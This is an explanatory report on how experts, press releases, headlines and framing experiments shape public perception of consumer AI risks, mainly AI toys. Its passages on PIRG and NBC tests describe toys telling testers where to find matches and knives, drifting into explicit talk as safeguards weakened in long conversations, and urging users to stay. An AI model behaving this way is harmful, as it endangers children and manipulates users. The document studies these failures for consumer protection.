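# How expert commentary in the media shapes public perception of the risks of consumer AI

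## What risk perception research measures, and what counts as expert commentary

Risk perception is how dangerous people judge something to be. Researchers measure it by surveying people or observing what they do. They have studied nuclear power, pesticides, cars and many other technologies this way since the late 1960s, and have recently added consumer AI products. Hardly anyone has statistics on the dangers of AI toys such as talking teddy bears, and much of what people hear about them comes from news stories in which experts warn or reassure.

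KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids* is a typical example. The San Francisco Bay Area television station ran it in early 2026, after Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, advised parents to keep AI toys away from children aged 5 and under and to use "extreme caution" up to age 12. Robbie Torney, who heads the group's AI assessments, said more than a quarter of the toys' outputs included inappropriate content, such as mentions of self-harm and drugs. State senator Steve Padilla had proposed a four-year ban on making and selling such toys for under-18s. The toy maker Curio replied that it works with child safety organisations and that parents are "always in the driver's seat".

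All the experts who give the warning work for Common Sense Media. Their evidence is what toys said in the group's own trials, and nobody in the story describes a child who was harmed. The absence of reported harm doesn't weaken the warning, since a good test finds a defect before it hurts someone. Parents still have to work out who is speaking, what they have shown, and what it means for a child at home.

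The toys connect to WiFi, pick up a child's request through a microphone, and use a large language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to generate an answer, which usually comes out of a speaker, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Consumer AI also includes general chatbots and the companion apps that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, but not software that an employer or a hospital applies to people. The same experts often assess more than one of these products. In October 2026, for example, Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers and found failures in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

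### Who speaks as an expert

In this report, expert commentary means any public statement about a product by someone the media present as having special knowledge. The term covers people with very different kinds of knowledge.

Advocacy groups supply many of the warnings. Veltman (2025) reported for NPR on an advisory from the children's safety nonprofit Fairplay in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*. More than 150 experts and groups endorsed the advisory, including the MIT professor Sherry Turkle, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that sues technology companies on behalf of families. Advocates tend to know the products and the gaps in the law. But because they exist to prevent harm to children, examples of toys failing are more useful to them than examples of toys working safely. The endorsements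 show that many people agree with the advisory, but they add no new tests.

Product testers, who work for consumer groups or newsrooms, know what a particular toy did when they tried to make it fail, but much less about how often it fails in ordinary play. Teresa Murray of the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, told Veltman that AI toys "potentially" collect children's voices, names and dates of birth. She then wondered what the toys might start talking to children about, and called it "terrifying". The first remark is about how the products work, and anyone can check it. The second is a guess, but listeners hear both from the same expert.

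Academics and clinicians bring knowledge of children. Researchers at the University of Cambridge studied children using AI toys and warned that a toy that misreads a child's feelings may leave the child without comfort from the toy or from an adult. They observed children directly, but their study covers a small part of the question, and university researchers have their own interest in findings that draw attention and funding. Dana Suskind, a pediatric surgeon and social scientist quoted by CBN News, argued that a teddy bear that doesn't talk back forces a child to invent stories, while AI toys often do that thinking for them. She bases her argument on what is known about play in general. *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, relies on a similar rule of thumb, that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy. Clinicians' evidence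 is also limited because children who had no trouble with a product seldom come to the clinic.

Manufacturers have the clearest financial reason to reassure the public, but they also hold the closest thing to a record of ordinary use. A Miko executive told Veltman that the company's robot processes its camera images on the device and never sends them to the cloud, which an outsider would need some effort to verify. Curio told KTVU that it keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks. Not every company reassures, however. After the BBC reported an alarming reply from a toy whose maker it could not trace, Paul Clarke, who founded the British AI toy maker Play Tech AI, said "We're crying out for the industry to be regulated" (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). He may well be sincere, but an identifiable firm would also gain from rules that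 an anonymous competitor cannot meet.

The term "expert" is used most loosely for generalists. KSL's *3 questions every parent should ask before buying an AI toy* introduced Sarah Kimmel as a "tech expert", and ABC News' *New safety report shows AI-powered toys concerns for kids* (2025) featured Bethany Braun-Silva, a "parenting expert". They usually turn other people's findings into advice. Kimmel's first question, what exactly the toy records, is sensible for a buyer, but asking it takes no special study of AI toys.

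### Hazard and risk

Much of the confusion in these stories comes from using "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, as people do in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity, for a stated group and period.

An imaginary toy that can tell a child how to light a match is a hazard, and a single recorded reply is enough to prove it. Suppose that 100,000 children own the toy, each has 200 conversations with it a year, and one conversation in 10,000 produces the reply. The toy then gives the reply 2,000 times a year. If one reply in 500 leads to a burn, the toy causes 4 burns a year, or 4 per 100,000 children. A second toy gives the reply ten times as often per conversation, but only 1,000 children own it. Each of those children runs ten times the risk (40 per 100,000), but the toy causes fewer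 than one burn a year in total. A risk estimate also has to include severity, because a blistered finger and a house fire each count as one event.

Testers usually report none of these numbers. In its own trials, Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of outputs from three toys unsuitable, and it rated the risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". Estimating risk from the 27% would require knowing how often children at home set off such outputs and what happens to those children afterwards.

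Even with complete data, researchers must choose how to express a risk. Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, two American risk analysts, pointed out that between 1950 and 1970 coal mining in the United States became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per miner. Which measure is relevant depends on whether one buys coal or mines it. AI toys pose the same problem, because products will rank differently depending on whether harm is measured per toy sold, per child or per hour of play.

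### How people rate hazards

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from behaviour how much risk a society accepts. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as with driving, than when others impose them. His method assumed that people found the risks they lived with acceptable. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people directly instead. Their study founded the psychometric paradigm, which uses rating scales to find out what makes a hazard feel risky.

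The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses in Eugene, Oregon. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. Besides overall risk and benefit, they rated each item on nine characteristics: whether exposure was voluntary, whether the effects were immediate, whether the people exposed understood the danger, whether science understood it, whether a person could control it, whether it was new, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it evoked dread, and whether it was likely to be fatal if something went wrong.

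People tended to see hazards they considered uncontrollable as catastrophic too, and new hazards as poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, to plot the hazards along those dimensions. In later work with 90 hazards, which Slovic summarised in *Perception of risk* (1987), two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, dread, covers lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, covers effects that are unobservable, delayed or not yet understood by science. A third, weaker factor was the number of people exposed. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* gives some of the resulting profiles. People thought dynamite deadly but fairly controllable, and microwave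 ovens poorly known but voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They rated nuclear power badly on nearly every characteristic, while cars, which kill far more people every year, raised few of these concerns.

Slovic and his colleagues also gave the 30 items to students, members of a business and service club, and 15 professional risk assessors. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the professionals ranked it twentieth and motor vehicles first. Across all 30 items, the professionals' risk ratings correlated at 0.92 with the best estimates of annual deaths, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the lay groups.

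The lay groups did not fully know the death tolls, but that does not explain why they ranked nuclear power so high. When the researchers asked for estimates of deaths, the League members and students who ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk also gave it the lowest death toll for an average year. The professionals had apparently taken "risk" to mean expected deaths, whereas the lay groups also counted dread, fairness and the possibility of a very bad year. This difference matters more to a reader of AI stories than the ranking does, because an expert and a parent can agree on every fact about a toy and still disagree about how risky it is.

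The expert half of this result is less well supported than its fame suggests. It comes from only fifteen people, generalists in risk assessment who judged everything from swimming to pesticides, most of it outside their own field. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies comparing experts and lay people and found little solid evidence that experts judge risk systematically differently or more accurately. Surveys have since measured gaps between experts and the public on AI, but the 1970s ratings cannot show which group is right about the risks of a chatbot.

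An AI toy would probably score high on unfamiliarity and near the middle on dread, though this placement is an illustration based on the definitions of the two factors, not a measured result. The toy is unfamiliar because it is new and because the feared effects on development would take years to appear, and parents cannot see them happening. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, links widespread fear of new technologies to this lack of answers. Dread would be limited because the toy will not kill thousands of people at once and a parent can take it away. It would be increased because the person exposed is a small child who did not choose the danger and cannot judge it, and because a story about self-harm raises the possibility of an extremely severe outcome. The toy would therefore sit near the microwave oven on the map, but with more dread,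 and its position could change with the news.

### How a signal grows or fades

The ratings describe individuals, but they do not explain how a tester's conversation with a toy bear comes to worry people who have never seen the bear. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain how this kind of concern spreads.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident or a published finding. In November 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma, a $99 bear from the Singaporean firm FoloToy, had told testers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sex. People then take the event as a signal of how large and how controllable the danger is. The strength of the signal doesn't have to match the damage. Slovic says a train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains,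 while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse is on the way. Kumma is an unfamiliar system in this sense because its vocabulary is open-ended.

The signal next passes through scientists, advocacy groups, newsrooms, agencies, and friends and relatives, which the framework calls stations. Each station selects, shortens and interprets the information, and may or may not pass it on. The volume of information, drama, and open dispute between experts all affect the signal at this stage. Amplification means the signal comes out stronger, and attenuation means it comes out weaker, as when a manufacturer persuades a reporter that the fault was a one-off.

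The public responds by worrying, avoiding the product, complaining or ignoring the event, and those responses have secondary effects on people who had no part in it. OpenAI, whose model powered Kumma, told Veltman that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the flagged toys a year later, after another PIRG report. Such effects can spread to other toy makers or to lawmakers, and each can become a new event that restarts the process.

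The framework works well as a checklist of things to look for but is thin as a theory, and it was proposed only as a conceptual framework. It describes more than it predicts. If worry rises after a report, the stations amplified the signal, and if worry falls, they attenuated it, so almost no outcome could count against the framework. NBC News tested AI toys in both 2025 and 2026 and reached almost identical conclusions, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. The framework could not have predicted which year's test would alarm more parents. The metaphor is also a problem, because an amplifier has a measurable input, and "amplified" therefore suggests that the public has exaggerated a true level of risk. People still disagree about what that level is for AI toys.

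### Framing and values

Much of what a station does to a signal is framing. Robert Entman, an American communication scholar, defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Padilla's part of the KTVU story has all four. The problem is danger to children, the cause is technology that has developed faster than its safety rules, the moral judgment is that children "cannot be used as lab rats for Big Tech", and the remedy is a moratorium. Curio's reply treats the problem as one of privacy settings and parental consent, and its remedy is an app. The two frames can give viewers different impressions of the danger even if everything both sides say is true.

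Cultural cognition, a theory that the Yale law professor Dan Kahan developed with Slovic and others, attributes the difference to the audience's values instead. According to the theory, people with an individualist outlook, who prize commerce, tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while those with an egalitarian outlook tend to believe it. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described scientists with elite credentials to Americans and found that people were much more likely to call a scientist an expert when his position on climate change, nuclear waste or handguns suited their own outlook. If that carries over to consumer AI, a warning from Fairplay will mostly convince people who already distrust technology companies, though it may not carry over very far. Critics such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argue that such values explain only a small fraction of the variation in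 perceived risk, and the anthropologist Mary Douglas, on whose work the theory draws, complained that its categories follow American political quarrels too closely. Parents who worry about talking teddy bears may also not divide along the same lines as Americans have over handguns for decades, because the toys have been an issue for only about a year.

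## How expert warnings about AI products are produced and chosen for the news

Most warnings about AI toys begin with a watchdog test, in which a consumer group or newsroom buys a product and tries to make it fail. The testers write up the results, a press officer shortens them, a reporter chooses someone to quote, an editor writes a headline, and other outlets copy the story. PIRG's toy reports of November 2025 and November 2026 are a good case for tracing these steps because the full 2025 report, a press release and many of the resulting stories are public.

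### The tests

PIRG has reported on toy safety every year for four decades, mostly on problems such as choking hazards and lead. It first included toys with chatbots in 2025. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for less than $200 each. One, a small plastic robot, could not stay connected to the internet. That left the Kumma bear; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a robot on wheels with a screen for a face.

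The testers asked each toy where to find dangerous household objects, tried to get it to discuss sex, drugs and violence, and told it they had to leave. They asked their questions at the start of a conversation and again later in a longer one, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

All three toys told testers where to find at least one dangerous object. Kumma suggested places to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the user to ask an adult. Miko 3, which the testers had set for a five-year-old, suggested where to find matches and plastic bags, and Grok did so only for plastic bags. All three tended to avoid sexual topics early in a conversation, but Kumma's safeguards failed in longer ones. After a tester mentioned one sexual topic, the bear's replies became more explicit and introduced themes the tester had not raised. Grok refused to talk about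 weapons even in a game about Norse warriors, and Miko 3 kept so little of a conversation in memory that it answered each question as if it were the first. But Grok and Miko 3 sometimes urged the tester to stay.

Testing long conversations made sense because OpenAI, whose model Kumma used by default, had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange goes on.

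Murray and colleagues are fairly open about the limits of their work. The toys gave different answers to the same question, so the published replies are "simply a sample". No child took part, although the team consulted developmental psychologists about its concerns and its method. PIRG thought a child was unlikely to ask about sex the way its testers did. It also disclosed that Kumma's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a model by the French company Mistral that a user has to select in place of the default. But its description of the method doesn't include the number of conversations, so readers cannot tell whether a quoted reply was typical or unusually bad.

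A year later PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) gives the fullest news account. Two of the seven, a GoLabs panda and an Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their filters weakened as conversations continued. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Kumma, the worst performer of 2025, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and one of them, a robotic pet from Ropet, took photos in a mode that its maker claims prevents this. The listening and photo-taking are better evidence about ordinary use than the explicit replies, since a family would run into them without asking anything unusual.

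NBC News ran its own tests of AI toys in 2026. A plush cat from the brand Contixo, advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three, described historical atrocities in graphic detail, according to Tangermann, who covered the tests for the technology site Futurism. Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple". Tangermann does not report what the testers asked, and his two accounts of the cat differ. In November he wrote that it was "eagerly" describing the atrocities. Two weeks later, in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026), he wrote that it could be "easily coaxed" into doing so. The difference matters because a toy that brings up atrocities unprompted is much more alarming than one that describes them after an adult keeps asking.

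Common Sense Media reported the percentage of outputs it judged unsuitable, as well as examples. That percentage depends on what the testers chose to ask, although it sounds like a measurement of everyday safety. If they had asked twice as many questions about drugs, the same toys would probably have scored worse. The group's one-word rating, "Unacceptable", is also easier to fit in a headline than a transcript is.

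University of Washington researchers watched eight children play with AI toys on campus, according to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026). The children were curious at first, then became frustrated and came to dislike the toys. A study of eight children is too small to show how often a toy misbehaves, but it does show what children ask it, which adult testers have to guess.

### The press release

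PIRG's findings had already lost detail within its own report. On the first page of the summary, PIRG writes that "some of these toys" will talk in depth about sexually explicit topics. Two pages later, and again in the main chapter, it attributes such talk to one toy, Kumma. "Some" isn't exactly false, because it introduces a list of faults found in different toys, but most readers will think at least two of the four toys talked this way.

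*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (2025), a press release from the New York Public Interest Research Group, repeats "some of these toys" and leaves out all the limits. It mentions that four toys were tested but not that one of them didn't work. It also leaves out the advice about matches and knives, so not every omission makes the story more frightening.

The release adds the claim that AI toys said inappropriate things "to children", although only adults had talked to them. It also adds a quotation from Teresa Murray, who said that "the scariest part" is that parents cannot see all the dangers a toy might pose. She was talking about lead and other toxic substances as well as chatbots, and what she said is true of both, but this kind of remark also makes a hazard feel unfamiliar.

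Petroc Sumner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, and colleagues measured this kind of change in health research in 2014. They compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. Of the releases, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% of those on animal research drew a stronger conclusion about humans. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. The equivalent figures were 81% and 18% for causal claims, and 86% and 10% for conclusions about humans. Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage.

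The study was observational, so it could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues followed it in 2019 with a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices. Releases with more careful claims were just as likely to get coverage. News headlines matched the evidence only slightly more often in the group assigned to careful claims (56% versus 52%), partly because press officers did not always use the wording they were given.

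Nobody seems to have done an equivalent audit of warnings about consumer AI. The closest work is on optimism about AI. In 2020 Myura Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that compared medical AI with clinicians. They found that 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least comparable, although researchers had tested only six of the systems in a real clinical setting. In 2022 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, read about 50 news articles on AI and listed 18 recurring faults, including letting people with a financial interest speak unchallenged and describing software as if it had intentions, as the word "eagerly" does. They didn't give rates for these faults, so their list can't be used to judge whether warnings about AI toys are exaggerated more or less often than health news. The toy stories do generalize from adult testers to children, much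 as health news generalizes from animals to humans.

### The choice of speakers

Reporters on a deadline usually quote whoever the press release offers, and PIRG's state branches make this easy. *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (Minnis, 2025) quotes a campaign associate from the Illinois branch, who gave an Illinois story a local voice but was describing tests done by other people. In Connecticut, *AI Toys, Counterfeits, Weak Oversight Drive New Warnings* (Ciaglo, 2025) names both PIRG and a children's hospital, and the hospital adds medical authority.

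A few people therefore supply much of the expert commentary. Rachel Franz, a program director at Fairplay, spoke to NPR in 2025 and appears in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, which describes Fairplay's advisory as the second big seasonal warning after PIRG's. In 2026 she appeared in the Daily Voice and Futurism stories and spoke to Newsweek for *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). A parent who saw several of these stories could easily think that several experts had reached the same conclusion independently.

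Quoting an outside expert might make news articles less likely to exaggerate. Femke Bossema and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed Sumner's British sample and added a Dutch one. Only about 7% of the news articles contained an expert quotation that wasn't in the press release. The odds that an article exaggerated a causal claim were 2.6 times higher when it quoted no outside expert. Reporters who seek a second opinion may be more careful in general, so the quotation itself may explain little of the difference.

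Expert-reaction services supply that second opinion. The Science Media Centre, a charity that opened in London in 2002, sends new studies to scientists in the field, collects their comments and passes them to journalists, often before an embargo lifts. It also lists the scientists' declared interests. In 2023, it published reactions to a statement about the risk of extinction from AI that many AI researchers and executives had signed. Critics object that journalists who get free quotations do less reporting of their own, and that companies are among the centre's funders. The service also works best for published research, because a scientist can assess a journal article in an afternoon. To assess PIRG's test properly, a scientist would have to buy the toy bear and examine it.

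Professional bodies work more slowly. The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025 and another on chatbots and wellness apps that November. Its panels review existing research, so an advisory reflects more than one person's opinion, but it can't be stronger than the available studies, and there are few on young children. Mitch Prinstein, a senior official of the association, told the US Senate that bots which interfere with the bond between child and caregiver have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". PIRG quoted him in its 2025 report but made the small mistake of calling him the head of the association, which gave his cautious guess more authority than it had. He was its chief of psychology strategy.

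Open letters show how much support a warning has. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show that they are safe. The signatures, like the endorsements of Fairplay's advisory, add no tests, but the letter did contain some research. The coalition found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many of them promoted for children as young as three despite having age settings of 16 to 18. Anyone can check this contradiction, so it is stronger evidence than the signatures.

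Lawsuits are another source, especially for chatbots. In the United States, reporters can generally repeat allegations from court filings with little legal risk, and the filings often quote private conversations that no tester could obtain. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. PIRG's report presents the family's account of what the chatbot told him as fact. OpenAI has denied in court that it caused his death and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. Each side's lawyers choose the passages that serve their client, so even genuine excerpts show only part of the conversations.

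Articles usually quote company spokespeople near the end, in a sentence or two. The spokespeople seldom dispute a test result, and some barely respond to it. On 23 November an Amazon spokesperson said that sellers must obey the law and that the company supports efforts "to put appropriate guardrails in place as this technology develops". In December, after Amazon had removed many of the toys, Giella quoted the same sentence about guardrails alongside a new one about requiring approval in advance. Parents can learn more from a second round of testing than from these statements. After PIRG tested its bunny, Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review, but the bunny failed again in 2026. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys after the 2025 report, and its bear then improved.

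Advocacy groups, lawyers and psychologists can have something to gain from their commentary, as academics and companies do. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund followed its 2025 toy findings with an email that ended with a request for donations. Lawyers may attract clients, and psychologists may lose patients to chatbots. These interests don't make a statement false. Companies have an extra advantage because they can withhold their own records, whereas PIRG published transcripts that its opponents can quote against it.

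### Who gets quoted on AI

The best-known count of AI news coverage dates from 2018, when Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

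The tone had become darker by the time ChatGPT arrived. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins collected 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found that impending danger was the most common theme. They studied only headlines, so they could not show whom the articles quoted. In 2025 Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos examined coverage of AI's harms in 27 countries. They found that broad social harms received the most coverage and environmental harms the least, but they classified only the harms and did not count who was quoted.

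No published study seems to have counted who speaks in stories about AI toys or companion chatbots. The stories that followed PIRG's and Fairplay's announcements mostly lead with campaigners and then give companies' responses, the reverse of what Brennen and his colleagues found for AI in general. This may be because a campaign prompted those stories. PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) appeared in October, before the holiday warnings. It features Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, who said that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. Counting only stories from late November would probably leave out people like her.

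### Headlines and copies

Headlines changed PIRG's findings in several ways. FOX 29's *AI and toxic materials in toys create urgent safety concerns for parents* ends with "study shows", which suggests academic research. SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* merges the 2025 report's separate sections on AI toys and imports. PIRG's main findings about imports concerned lead and other toxic substances, although the AI toy Kumma did ship from China.

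The most common change is to add a child to the account. PIRG's subtitle describes toys that "can have disturbing conversations", and a caption in Ciaglo adds "with children". ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) also add children. In PIRG's summary, a toy acts dismayed "when you say you have to leave", which becomes when "the child disengages" in Minnis. The inference is natural because companies sell these toys for children, but it presents a possible event as one that happened.

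An article can also have more than one headline. One TechRadar article appears in one place as *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?*, a mild title for a parent's opinion piece, and in another under a title about a malfunctioning toy that tells children "I can't help with killing you". The quoted words are a refusal. Tangermann's headline mentions "Chucky", a murderous doll from a series of horror films, but the "incidents" it refers to were largely tests.

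Other editors kept the detail, which shows that a careful version was possible with the same material. Daily Voice put the word "tests" in its headline and reported Kumma's improvement. The National (2025) included PIRG's view that chatbots could give children personalised help with learning.

Newsrooms that do their own testing also have a reason to stress its importance. The headline of WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) links Amazon's decision to the Atlanta station's own report. Franz, in Giella, linked the decision to the coalition's letter and PIRG's findings. The headline gives the correct order of events, but many viewers will think it means that the station's investigation caused the removal.

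News outlets then republish whichever version came first. Minnis wrote his story for The Center Square, a news service, and the same text ran in the Daily Signal and in Beecher Local's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ report sounds alarm on AI toys* (2025). Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, also republished an NPR story, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), which repeats that "some AI toys" talk in depth about explicit topics. By then at least three newsrooms had attributed this behavior to several toys, and readers would have had to open PIRG's report itself to find out that it involved only one, the Kumma bear.

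## How the framing of a news story changes judgments of AI

A framing experiment tests whether a change to a news story, such as adding a child to the headline, changes what readers think. Researchers write two or more versions of the story, give each version to a different group of people, and ask everyone the same questions. A computer assigns people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion of AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the story caused the difference. Many experiments add a control group, which sees no framed story.

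Researchers usually report the result as a coefficient, which in the simplest case is the average answer in one group minus the average in the comparison group. Suppose people rate AI's effect on society from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very beneficial), and the control group averages 4.5. If people who read a critical article average 3.7, the coefficient is -0.80, a difference of about 13% of the scale's six-point range. The coefficient doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Every reader might have moved by 0.8 points, or one in five might have moved by four points and the rest not at all.

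### Long articles and single sentences

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Science Communication*, surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024 using mock news articles of about 400 words and seven-point scales. The negative article moved beliefs about AI's impact by -0.80, while the positive article moved them by +0.40. The negative article also raised support for regulating AI by 0.21, and the positive one did not change it.

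A weakness in the experiment could have distorted the measured difference between the two articles' effects. Palm and colleagues removed people who read too fast, but only from the groups that had been given an article, so those groups were no longer quite comparable to the control group. If hasty people tend to like AI more than others do, removing them would lower the average in both article groups, making the negative article's effect look larger than it was and the positive article's effect look smaller. If each article had really moved beliefs by 0.60, lowering both averages by 0.20 would be enough to produce the published numbers.

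Removing some readers from the analysis probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the researchers had removed a fifth of the readers, that group would have to have rated AI a point higher than everyone else to account for it. The 1.20-point gap between the two articles is more trustworthy because the same rule applied to both. The paper's text also gives identical coefficients for two outcomes, which may be a copying error, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

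Much shorter frames barely moved opinion in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read a sentence saying that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". The researchers then asked whether people supported developing AI, funding it or banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. The average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 after neither sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. Only the 0.18 gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was less than 5% of the scale, compared with 20% for Palm and colleagues' two articles.

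Length is an obvious reason for the contrast, but the two teams also asked different questions. Palm and colleagues measured beliefs about AI's impact, which an article on that subject addresses directly, whereas Bingaman and colleagues asked people what should happen to the technology. A story can convince someone that AI does harm without changing their view of what governments should do about it. Palm and colleagues' results fit this, since the article that moved beliefs by 0.80 moved support for regulation by only about a quarter as much.

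Bingaman and colleagues also tested pictures and found that images of menacing film robots had no clear effect alone, but did when combined with text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film robots with the frightening sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw ordinary voice assistants with the hopeful one. A picture of a sinister doll may therefore strengthen a warning about AI toys, although this effect was also small and pictures of toys may not work the same way as pictures of film robots.

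### When a few words cancel a frame

The effect of a frame also depends on the wording around it. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. The articles also varied in whether they described the chatbot in human terms (such as warmth and empathy), machine terms (such as precision and objectivity) or neither.

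People who read about progress trusted AI more, by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, but this estimate applies only to articles that described the chatbot in neither human terms, such as "warm", nor machine terms, such as "precise". Human terms reduced the effect of the progress frame by 0.40 and machine terms reduced it by 0.48, leaving effects of about 0.03 and -0.05, both close to zero. The reduction for machine terms remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the reduction for human terms did not. The claim in the paper's abstract that progress framing increased trust is therefore too general.

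Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured people who had read about risk, while people who had read about progress needed no reassurance. If AI toys work the same way, a reporter who mentions a toy's carefully engineered filters could undo much of a warning in the same story. But an experiment about a medical chatbot is weak evidence about toys, and many of the participants may not have been reading closely. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but they relaxed the rule before analysing the data because it would have removed 73.5% of participants. Careless answers tend to obscure real differences, so the effects on attentive readers may be larger.

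In an experiment on factory robots rather than consumer AI, the framing of a news story changed judgments of safety nearly three times as much as judgments of benefits. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 Germans a short newspaper article about robots that work alongside people. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the robots' safety at 61.4 after a positive article and 55.8 after a negative one. They rated the robots' benefits at 64.8 and 62.8, respectively.

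Brauner and colleagues also conclude that risk becomes a "dealbreaker" after negative news, because people who perceive a high risk give less weight to the benefits. The reverse seems to be true in their data. The variable they call "risk" is a safety score, since their published averages only work out if a high score means safe. In the analysis of how people weigh risks against benefits, they appear to have changed the sign of the main effect to turn safety into risk, but not the sign of the interaction. If so, benefits counted for more among people who thought the robots dangerous than among those who thought them safe. This possible error doesn't affect the simple averages.

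Two of the robot articles also made contradictory factual claims. The positive one reported that severe injuries could fall by 30%, and its negative counterpart reported that they could rise by 30%. A reader who believes the negative article has good reason to think robots are more dangerous. When an experiment changes the facts as well as the emphasis, its coefficient measures both framing and learning from new facts, and only the framing effect is a reason to worry about how journalists write.

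### Why warnings may outweigh reassurance

Palm and colleagues' negative article changed beliefs twice as much as their positive one. A common explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. According to the theory, people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. For example, a parent who reads that a talking bear might teach a child new words and might also explain how to light a match would give more weight to the match, even if the benefit and the harm were equally likely and equally important.

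Fear may also affect judgment in a way that hope doesn't. In Silva Luna and colleagues' second experiment, people who read an article about progress were less afraid than people who read one about risk, and those who were less afraid trusted a chatbot more. The experiment found no such effect through hope, but the effect through fear was tiny, at about 0.05 on a seven-point scale.

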